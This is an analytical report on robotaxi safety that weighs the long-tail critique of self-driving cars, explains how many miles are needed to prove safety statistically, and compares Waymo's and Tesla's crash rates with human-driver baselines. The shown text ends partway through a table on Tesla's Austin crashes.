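A taxi company doesn't have to handle every situation, because it can exclude snow, freeways or whole cities. Doing so removes surprises that its engineers have never seen and couldn't have fixed. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and repair raised the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. If 90% of the surprises happened on roads the company could avoid, avoiding them would raise that distance to 10 million miles.

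Waymo uses its limits this way. Brooks notes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the company withdrew from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and it did so again in November.

Limiting a car to certain operating conditions has weaknesses too. The car has to recognise when it has left those conditions, for example because a storm breaks halfway through a trip. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists this as one of four features that set such vehicles apart, since human drivers used to do it. Many rare situations also arise within the limits, as wet concrete, parades and overturned trailers all occur on mapped streets in fine weather.

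Growth also undermines the limits, because expanding to new cities exposes the vehicles to new kinds of surprises and a larger fleet encounters familiar kinds more often. If Waymo quintuples its fleet as planned and the rate of surprises per mile stays the same, the weekly number will rise about fivefold.

### Stopping and asking for help

Marcus's response to the parade was to stop and wait. A car that slows down whenever it can't interpret a scene could do the same without recognizing the parade. For this to work, the software has to detect when it can't interpret a scene, and Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in these situations.

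In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks describes a case from November 2025. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet on Brooks's steep street in San Francisco, and the load stuck out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards it until it backed away, and it tried twice more before turning round. He thinks it would have hit the load and that a remote worker eventually redirected it, but both are inferences. The car was able to stop, but its software kept treating the way ahead as safe.

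Stopping can also cause trouble when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike and staff fell behind. Waiting cars added to the jams until Waymo suspended the service. Dark signals are a familiar problem, but it was a surprise for so many to go dark together. The long-tail arithmetic leaves out this kind of event because it is based on surprises happening one at a time.

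Marcus raised a further objection in *Rethinking "driverless cars"* in November 2023. He called driverless services that use remote help "remotely-assisted" driving, which he said was basically driver assistance with the assistant outside the car. SAE International's standard does not class remote assistance that way, but Marcus is right that companies' safety figures describe software and people working together. A passenger can reasonably judge the combination, but those figures don't show whether the software can handle novel situations alone.

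### What the driverless record can answer

Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, replies to critics that automated vehicles should be compared with human drivers, who also make mistakes, and that a strange failure makes headlines because a robot was involved. This is a stronger reply to the long-tail argument than it may seem, because crash counts include rare situations as often as they occur, whether or not an engineer foresaw them. The total number of failures can therefore be measured even when the individual kinds can't be listed in advance.

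Over 270 million driverless miles, Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. If unfamiliar situations often led its cars to injure people, that rate would be higher. Marcus's argument that a system can't be trusted because it fails at odd things therefore no longer holds for this service and for harms common enough to measure.

Deaths are still too few for a useful comparison with human drivers. At the 2024 US rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, which Defant quotes, human driving over the same distance would result in only about three deaths.

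The record also covers only past software on past streets. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compared driverless cars to a treatment so effective that doctors end the trial early and give it to everyone. Schneier thought the neurosurgeon's article sounded like an advertisement for Waymo. A more basic flaw in the comparison is that a drug stays the same after its trial, while Waymo keeps changing its software and moving into new cities.

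### How the forecasts turned out

| Marcus's forecast | Made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In a few years people will see the industry as an "epic fail, crushed by outliers" | November 2023 | Wrong so far |
| Uber and Lyft will need human drivers for quite some time | November 2023 | Held |
| Owners won't hire out their own cars as self-driving taxis this decade | November 2023 | Held so far |
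| In 2025, driverless cars will serve a modest number of cities, mainly in the West and in good weather | January 2025 | Mostly held |
| In 2029, driverless rides will be common but available in under half of major cities | 2025 | Open |

Of Marcus's forecasts, the "epic fail" one followed most directly from his theory. It looked reasonable at the time, because Cruise had just suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors closed the company a year later. Marcus had also repeated a rumour that Waymo needed special rules for each stretch of road. If true, its methods might not work in new places. Brooks counted three Waymo cities at the start of 2025 and five at the end, and Waymo has launched in ten more since, so whatever local work a new city requires has not stopped the expansion.

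Marcus's forecast for 2025, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, was much more modest. Its phrase "mainly in the West" is doubtful if he meant Western countries, given the size of Baidu's driverless service in China that autumn. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts for 2025 as correct and made no forecast about driverless cars for 2026. The 2029 forecast comes from a list on the Manifold prediction market page *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. Marcus also has a bet with Nathan Young on how Waymo's progress compares with that of Tesla's robotaxis. The Metaculus question about it, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025), closes to forecasts on 31 December 2026.

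In 2023 Marcus wrote that "driving everywhere all the time" was insane without a solution to rare situations. He also made the separate claim that no car then on the road had earned trust. The record is strong evidence against applying this second claim to Waymo's present service, and his later forecasts accept that limited services will spread. The first claim still holds, because nobody operates a car that can drive everywhere. In July 2025, *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) used a near-accident with an oncoming train to argue that Tesla's robotaxis still needed people on board. Tesla has since removed them in eight cities, which is still a limited service.

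Brooks has had to adjust more openly. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco. He defends the forecast by arguing that people still help the cars and that Waymo's stopping places are limited. Ruling out human help is a stricter test than SAE International sets for level 4, and it makes the forecast hard to refute.

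His prediction that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have such services before 2028 looks more likely to be right. In the summer of 2026 he declared it correct early, and agreed to count services with remote assistance. He assumed that Waymo would end the year with ten cities and need to quintuple that number in 2027. Starting from 15 cities, it would need to more than triple its total, which still looks unlikely.

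### What would count against each side

Crash rates in the first weeks after a launch in a new city are more informative than another video of a taxi failing, because both sides expect such failures. If those rates match the ones in Waymo's older cities, before engineers have had time to learn from local incidents, the software is generalising better than Marcus's theory predicts. A jump in crashes with each launch would support his theory, as would an incident log in which the share of new kinds of failure stays high as the miles accumulate, or faults that return after retraining.

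This winter in Denver will test whether Waymo's cars can handle snow. In January 2026 Brooks noted that Waymo had not said when it would serve cities with heavy snow, and it opened in Denver about eight months later. If its cars carry passengers through snowstorms without a higher crash rate or a surge in calls for help, the "good weather" part of Marcus's forecasts will look dated. If Waymo suspends the service whenever snow settles, passengers may be perfectly safe, but the company will not have solved the problem of driving in snow.

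The strongest evidence against the companies would be a serious crash in which a car, well within its operating conditions, misread something and drove into it at normal speed without requesting help. Neither a limited service area nor a policy of stopping when in doubt protects against such a crash. To test a claim that a car can drive anywhere, an outsider should choose unfamiliar roads and have the car drive them repeatedly without advance mapping or remote help.

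## Working out how many miles are needed

Traffic deaths are so rare that a fleet needs a very long record before its death rate means much. The US had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, or one every 91 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). A fleet with twice that death rate would still have about an even chance of driving 30 million miles without a death.

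### A record with no deaths

Suppose a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, and every mile carries the same small, independent risk. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. A dangerous fleet can have a clean record by luck, so statisticians usually reject any rate at which that luck would have less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives the limit:

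r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a fleet drives n miles with no deaths, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n deaths per mile. A fleet whose true rate was 3/n would have about a one in twenty chance of driving that far without a death.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's whole fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode at the time.

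### After a death, or to prove an improvement

If k deaths have occurred, the calculation uses the chance of k or fewer deaths. The limit is the value of m = rn at which e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + mᵏ/k!) equals 0.05.

| Deaths so far | m at the limit | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
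| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |
| 5 | 10.51 | 964 million |

A regulator should fix the distance in advance, because a company that repeats the test every month and stops as soon as it passes has more than a 5% chance of passing wrongly.

It takes far more driving to prove a modest improvement. Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet that is truly 20% safer than human drivers, with a rate r₁ of 0.872 against the human rate r₀ of 1.09. Their formula is

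n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of approving a fleet that is no better than humans to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a fleet that is 20% better an 80% chance of proving it. Together they require about 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842, the requirement falls to 5 billion, but the better fleet then fails half the time. Because the gap between the rates is squared, small improvements take far more miles to prove, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. Large improvements take far fewer. A fleet 80% safer than humans would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allows no more than two deaths in 578 million miles.

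Derek Jones, a software researcher, called one of RAND's timescales, 400 years of driving, "just silly" because nothing limits a company to 100 cars. Lorenzo Strigini, a professor of software reliability, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove before putting its cars into mass use. Chambers (2025) reproduces the exchange in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. A large fleet collects miles quickly, as Jones argued, but other road users bear the risk meanwhile.

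### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Human driving over that distance would result in an estimated three deaths or so, and newer death rates barely change that estimate. It is 3.0 at the 2025 rate and 2.8 at the rate for the first half of 2026, which NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives as 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles.

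Vehicles involved in fatal crashes are a better unit than deaths, because a list of Waymo's fatal crashes includes every one in which a Waymo was hit, whoever caused it. Fatal crashes in the US involve about one and a half vehicles on average, so about four human-driven vehicles would have been in a fatal crash over the same distance.

News and crash reports describe two fatal crashes during the miles Waymo has driven. *waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a weak source, reports that in January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph ran into stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a man died. Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025) relays Waymo's account that in September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right, and another vehicle then hit the rider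 and fled. A copy of the federal filing, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph.

There may have been a third. Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths, but its rates for crashes with a serious injury or a death imply three such crashes, one around Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not obtain a police report, so three is not a firm maximum. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) covers a death in Dallas, where a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's data excludes this death because it happened in August, after the cut-off, and Dallas is not among the five areas covered.

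Human drivers with an expected four fatal crashes would have two or fewer about 24% of the time, so Waymo's two could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo runs from 0.09 to 2.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the comparable human rate is about 1.6. The data therefore make it unlikely that Waymo's cars are in fatal crashes at twice the human rate, but cannot establish that their rate is lower. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Counting the Dallas crash and assuming no further fatal crashes, it would need about 490 million miles to show a lower rate than human drivers.

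If both crashes are excluded because other people apparently caused them, the human figure needs the same exclusion, since the national rate includes deaths in which the surviving driver did nothing wrong. With zero deaths, the limit after 271.3 million miles would be 1.10 per 100 million, the same as the national rate for 2025 before that exclusion. If the exclusion halved the expected four, a fleet no better than human drivers would still have a 14% chance of none.

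The national rate is also a rough guide because it covers motorcycles, rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Waymo advises against using a national average.

### When old miles stop counting

All these calculations assume that the car and the way people use it stay the same. In the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread, Koopman (2025) wrote that every software update and every change in the surroundings "potentially invalidates previous experience". Chambers, a systems engineer, goes further and argues that changing one line of code or one parameter in a neural network voids any claim based on safe operating hours. His example is an internet outage in July 2019, when one faulty rule at the network company Cloudflare took many websites offline.

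Chambers's version is too strict. An update usually leaves most of the software, the sensors and the remote staff unchanged, and a company that has released many updates without a rise in crashes has some evidence about the next one. But that evidence is mostly about typical updates, and is much weaker for the rare update that introduces a serious fault.

No single software version will ever drive enough miles to show whether it is as safe as a human driver. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and changes its software weekly. A week without a death shows only that the version's death rate is below about 75 per 100 million miles, nearly 70 times the human rate. Even a fault that raised the death rate to ten times the human rate could go unnoticed for a while, since ruling it out would take about 27 million miles without a death, or seven weeks of driving.

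Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data, and that researchers have long pooled data on different manufacturers' automatic braking systems. This is reasonable for estimating how the service has affected safety so far. Waymo judges new releases through a separate approval process, and a regulator should not accept the pooled record as a substitute for that process. Comparing injury crash rates between releases would be a useful check, because pooling is easier to defend if those rates have changed little.

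New roads need a separate check because a good record on city streets does not rule out problems on other roads. Waymo's mileage comes from Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

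### What engineers knew before the driving began

Two pairs of aerospace researchers, Butler and Finelli and Littlewood and Strigini, reached a similar result in the early 1990s. Both concluded that operating experience alone could not establish the very low failure rates that aviation requires. Ladkin (2025), who started the mailing-list thread, was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock cited neither pair. Littlewood and Strigini used a target of one accident per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, proving that would take 3 billion hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. The target for cars is much looser. At 25 mph, the US death rate is roughly 275 deaths per billion hours, which is why a large taxi fleet can come close to driving enough hours to test it.

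Airliners still enter service because regulators also consider how engineers designed and tested them. Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with the miles driven. It starts with a probability that the system is safe, based on the engineering, and updates it as the miles accumulate. Strigini and his colleagues reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem this way, arguing that nobody builds such a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence beforehand.

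A simplified example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose the car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate of 1.09 or just above the human rate. Every mile without a death makes the safer possibility slightly more likely.

| Confidence in the safer possibility before driving | Clean miles needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
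| 95% | None |

Good engineering evidence can cut the requirement from 275 million miles to 76 million, but someone who starts with 50% confidence needs more miles than the simple formula gives. For someone who starts with 80% confidence, one death raises the requirement from 159 million miles to 394 million.

This answers the claim that only hundreds of millions of miles could justify trust, but much of the argument is then about the starting figure. Strigini concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence before it. A company therefore has to justify the 90% figure with engineering evidence, which is the purpose of a safety case.

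### Counting commoner crashes instead of deaths

Researchers can get answers sooner by counting less severe crashes. In the areas where Waymo operates, about 1.61 human-driven vehicles are in a crash that sets off an airbag for every million miles driven. That rate is roughly 150 times the national death rate. Proving a 20% improvement takes about 77 million miles for airbag crashes, compared with 11 billion for deaths.

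Airbag deployment is also a fairly objective marker of a hard impact, because airbags go off whether or not anyone reports the crash. In a study of driverless crashes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, treated every airbag crash as serious enough to report to the police, partly because of the higher impact speed (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

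Airbag crashes can be used to estimate deaths only if a fleet's airbag crashes are about as likely to kill as human drivers' are. A fleet with 80% fewer airbag crashes saves no lives if each crash is five times as deadly. Waymo's airbag crashes could well be less deadly, since it designs its cars to keep to the speed limit and requires passengers to wear seat belts. They could also be more deadly, if the crashes its cars avoid are mostly mild and the rest involve speeding drivers whom no car could escape.

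The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety has questioned the airbag measure. In an analysis described in the news article *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, the group found that 45% of Waymo's reported crashes happened with no passengers in the car, when there is often nothing to trigger the rear or passenger-side airbags. Waymo responds to such objections by saying that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. The company's main measure also counts airbags in the other vehicles, so even if an empty Waymo's airbags did not fire, the measure would miss only some crashes.

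The group also found that about 80% of Waymo's crashes were rear-end crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers. Most rear-end crashes are mild, which suggests fewer deaths per crash. But both known fatal crashes in Waymo's miles began when another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

Those two fatal crashes allow a rough test of whether the substitutes show how far deaths have fallen. Waymo reports 82% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. If fatal crashes had fallen by 82%, we would expect 0.7 instead of four, and the chance of two or more would be about 16%. If they had fallen by 95%, we would expect 0.2, and the chance of two or more would be about 2%. This can't settle the question, because there are so few crashes and the comparison uses a national death rate, but an insurer should not assume that Waymo has cut deaths by 95%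 just because serious injuries have fallen by that much.

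## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver between 2021 and 2024. Over that distance, they crashed 88% less often, 68% less often or 83% more often than human drivers, depending on which crashes one counts.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those a person would clearly report to police | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
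| Those a person would clearly or possibly report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Every reported crash on a public road | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The counts come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The human rate covers only crashes recorded by police. But companies must report automated vehicles' crashes to NHTSA under the federal Standing General Order, which until June 2025 covered any physical contact. In about 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. The bottom row of the table therefore compares Waymo crashes that include very minor contact with human crashes that police recorded.

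### Building a human baseline

A fair comparison starts with an outcome that is recorded for both automated vehicles and human drivers. Waymo compares crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, crashes that set off any vehicle's airbag, and crashes in which anyone reported an injury. Injuries to passengers, cyclists and people in other cars all count. Companies had to report all three outcomes before and after the 2025 rule change, which mainly affected minor damage. Waymo (2025) describes in its release notes how it handled the change.

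The next step is to compare driving on similar roads. Waymo takes human crashes and mileage from state records for the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then weights each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 75% of its driving downtown should be compared with a baseline of 5.0, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets.

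NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides human drivers' injury-crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo does not correct the other two outcomes for underreporting.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the US had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the matching human rate is 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look nearly 80% worse than them.

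Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, as is done in the data for human drivers. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police data don't include such vehicles either. So if a Waymo or a human driver braked strangely and caused two other cars to collide, the car that braked would not be counted.

### Waymo's results through June 2026

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
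|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes for its 271.3 million rider-only miles. For example, a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, implies 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones.

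With only three serious crashes, Waymo's result could partly reflect luck. A true average of 0.62 crashes over this distance would produce three or more only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 8.77 would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. These limits are 1% and 15% of the 58 crashes expected at the human rate, so the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%.

That interval doesn't account for error in the human baseline. If the true baseline were half as high, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 70% to 98%.

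A bigger concern is how Waymo classifies crashes as serious. It requests the police report only if its own filing to NHTSA listed the worst injury as serious or fatal, and it counts the crash only if the police report also lists a serious or fatal injury. A crash that Waymo filed as "moderate" and police recorded as serious would therefore be missing from its count, while crashes in the human baseline are classified from the police record alone. Waymo also leaves out cases where it hasn't obtained the report. Four missing crashes would lower the reduction to 88%.

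Delayed police reports may also have made the latest figures look better. Waymo's results through December 2025 showed 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected of human drivers, or 35 fewer, which also implies three actual crashes. Human drivers would have had about 20 more such crashes over the miles Waymo has added since, and Waymo has recorded none. This is encouraging, but police reports still to come could change that count.

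The method behind these updates comes from peer-reviewed work by a Waymo team. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes (interval 87% to 99%). Over nearly five times the mileage, the reduction is still 96%, with 15 crashes compared with an expected 404.

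Waymo's advantage is much smaller when one vehicle runs into the back of another. It has had 88 such injury crashes against an expected 169, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues separated two-vehicle crashes of this kind by which vehicle struck the other. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second difference could be due to chance, since its interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. Still, there is no sign that Waymo's cars are hit from behind more often than human drivers, as would be expected if they often stopped in ways that surprised the drivers behind them.

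*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) checks the pattern without using mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports with the mix for human drivers. If Waymo's intersection crashes have fallen by more than its other crashes, they should make up a smaller share of its total than they do for human drivers. The paper finds that this method agrees with the mileage-based one. However, the mix of crash types can't show whether the total is high or low.

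### Insurance claims

Insurance data don't depend on crashes being reported to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of third-party liability claims, which people make when they hold another vehicle responsible for damage or injury. The first compared Waymo with a human baseline drawn from more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles of driving, adjusted to the zip codes where Waymo operated. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than the baseline and no bodily injury claims.

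The second study covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the about 78 expected from human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the about 26 expected. The confidence interval for the reduction in bodily injury claims runs from 72% to 99%. Both injury claims were still open when the study came out.

The two studies of liability claims come closer than Waymo's crash counts to measuring crashes that were the car's fault, because a driver who runs into the back of a stopped Waymo usually has no claim against it. People may be quicker to claim against a large company than against a neighbour, which would raise Waymo's claim rate. The claims figures are the most directly useful ones for an insurer, but Waymo employees helped write both studies.

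### An independent recount

The IIHS study is the best check by people outside the company. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash records for all operators and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, trivial events that weren't crashes and cases where a person was driving. That left 736 crashes. Three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They accepted a judgment if at least two of them agreed, and discussed the remaining crashes until they reached agreement.

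They judged 22% of the crashes to be clearly or possibly reportable. They tested this subjective judgment against the federal records, which listed police involvement in 68% of the crashes they called reportable and 16% of those they called unreportable. They also counted every possibly reportable crash against the companies.

Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate, with an interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had two crashes, its rate was slightly higher than the human rate. For injury crashes, Waymo's overall rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

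Despite that agreement, the human baselines differ widely in San Francisco, where IIHS's is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's is 6.71. In Phoenix the baselines are 1.33 and 1.95, a gap that almost exactly matches Waymo's 47% correction for unreported crashes. The correction also explains nearly all of the gap in Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is still more than three times as high as IIHS's after accounting for the correction.

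Geography probably explains much of the rest. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weighted its baseline towards the dense streets where its taxis drive. Teoh and colleagues also warn that the official mileage for San Francisco jumped in 2024, possibly because of an error, and that many California crash records lack coordinates. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because its taxis mostly replace driving in the city. But the choice matters because San Francisco accounts for over half of the injury crashes that Waymo says human drivers would have had. With IIHS's human crash rate for San Francisco, plus the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction falls from 82% to about 71%.

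An earlier study shows that a company's driverless cars can also do worse than human drivers in such comparisons. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers, who do similar work on similar streets. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the Uber drivers over about a million miles, and Cruise had a much higher one.

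### The critics and the replies

Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, written for Bloomberg in January 2026, collects the doubts of several independent researchers. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, in The Argument, is a point-by-point reply by a writer who discloses being married to a Google employee.

Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that he hadn't seen an unbiased analysis and that "we don't have the raw data". The Argument answers that anyone can download Waymo's crash list, and that journalists at the newsletter Understanding AI regularly check it and have found occasional errors. IIHS has since produced the kind of outside analysis Liu wanted. Carol Flannagan, who studies crash data at the same university, praised the consistency of the results across cities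 in Waymo (2026), the company's June update.

Outsiders still depend on Waymo for its mileage, which no federal rule requires it to publish, and IIHS also used the company's figures. But Waymo would have to be overstating its miles more than fivefold to account for the whole reduction in injury crashes, and California's ride reports provide a partial check on the mileage.

Zipper also cites Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, who calculated that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. Waymo's rate here counts vehicles in fatal crashes, while the national rate counts deaths. The Argument estimates that human-driven vehicles are in a fatal crash about once per 56 million miles, which puts Waymo slightly ahead. Koopman would instead divide each death among the vehicles involved, which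 gave Waymo 0.47 deaths at that point. There have been too few deaths for any method to settle the matter, and Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, calls Waymo's claims that it is already saving lives "hype".

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, and cars without modern safety equipment. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average doesn't make a fleet "safe". To exclude older cars, the second Swiss Re study compared Waymo with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions barely changed, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. Nobody has compared Waymo with sober drivers alone, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Drunk drivers would have to be involved in more than four in five human injury crashes to explain Waymo's result. A consistently attentive driver is a harder standard, and no crash data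 exist for one.

**Slower roads.** Liu objects that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving out freeways doesn't fully answer this objection, because the human baseline still includes fast main roads. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. At least a fifth of the human crashes, and none of Waymo's, happened on roads with limits above 45 mph. Waymo's weighting by area should remove some of this difference, but it doesn't match speed limits. The Argument points out that San Francisco's streets have more crashes overall than the national average, but impacts on faster roads tend to be harder, so Liu's objection matters most for the 95% figure.

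Waymo's results page describes a comparison on surface streets, but doesn't state whether the 271.3 million miles include its freeway driving. If they do, those easier miles lower its crash rate. The effect is probably small. If 10% of the miles were on freeways and had no injury crashes, the reduction in injury crashes on surface streets would be 80% instead of 82%.

Robotaxis sometimes drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Koopman told Zipper that he would expect only a third as much harm to occupants in a robotaxi as in an ordinary taxi. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car. The IIHS data allow a rough estimate of the effect. Of the 33 Waymos with people in them, 15 were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 6 of the 31 empty ones. If all 64 cars had been occupied and had crashes with injuries at the same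 rate as the 33, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. The same adjustment would cut Waymo's 82% to about 75%. Five of the 33 occupied cars had someone without a seat belt, so Liu's worry that robotaxi passengers won't buckle up has some basis despite Waymo's seat-belt rule.

Waymo's cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance, according to Quartz, citing the *Los Angeles Times*. Waymo reports 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which is some evidence that the results carry over to a new mapped city. But the comparison covers only five areas, none of which gets much snow, and most of the cities Waymo has entered since have too few miles to include.

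Several of these objections could be right at once, so it helps to know how much each would change the figure for injury crashes.

| Change to Waymo's comparison | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Assume every Waymo was occupied | About 75% |
| Drop the correction for unreported crashes | 74% |
| Use IIHS's human rate for San Francisco, with the correction | About 71% |
| Use IIHS's human rates in four cities and drop the correction everywhere | About 55% |
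| The previous row, with every Waymo occupied | About 38% |

The last two rows are deliberately biased against Waymo, because they compare every injury anyone alleged in a Waymo crash with only the injuries reported to police in crashes involving human drivers. Waymo's injury rate is still lower. A city official can be confident that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets it serves, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

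Fewer crashes per mile may not mean fewer crashes overall. Zipper gives the example of cars that are 20% safer but increase driving by 30%, so that total crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Waymo replies that it would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% to cancel its benefit. Waymo understates its case, because at 18% of the human injury rate, its cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. However, miles driven without a passenger reduce the benefit. If a Waymo drives two miles in total for each mile with a passenger, the reduction compared with a private car making the same trip is about 64%. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a train or bus may be adding risk, since both are very safe.

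### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record. By January 2026, the company had reported 14 crashes in Austin. Outsiders estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. Headlines called this four times worse than human drivers, based on Tesla's own estimate that the average American driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

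Chance alone can't explain the gap. The 95% interval for 14 crashes is 7.7 to 23.5, which puts the true rate between one crash per 34,000 miles and one per 104,000 miles, well above the human rate of one per 229,000 miles. But the comparison mixes different kinds of crash. Tesla must report its robotaxis' crashes to NHTSA whether or not the police know about them. The human rate is much closer to the rate for police-reported crashes. Nationally, a vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles.

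IIHS's human rate for Austin, 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles, gives a better idea of the possible range.

| Tesla crashes a person would have reported to police | Per million miles | Compared with Austin drivers |
|---|---|---|
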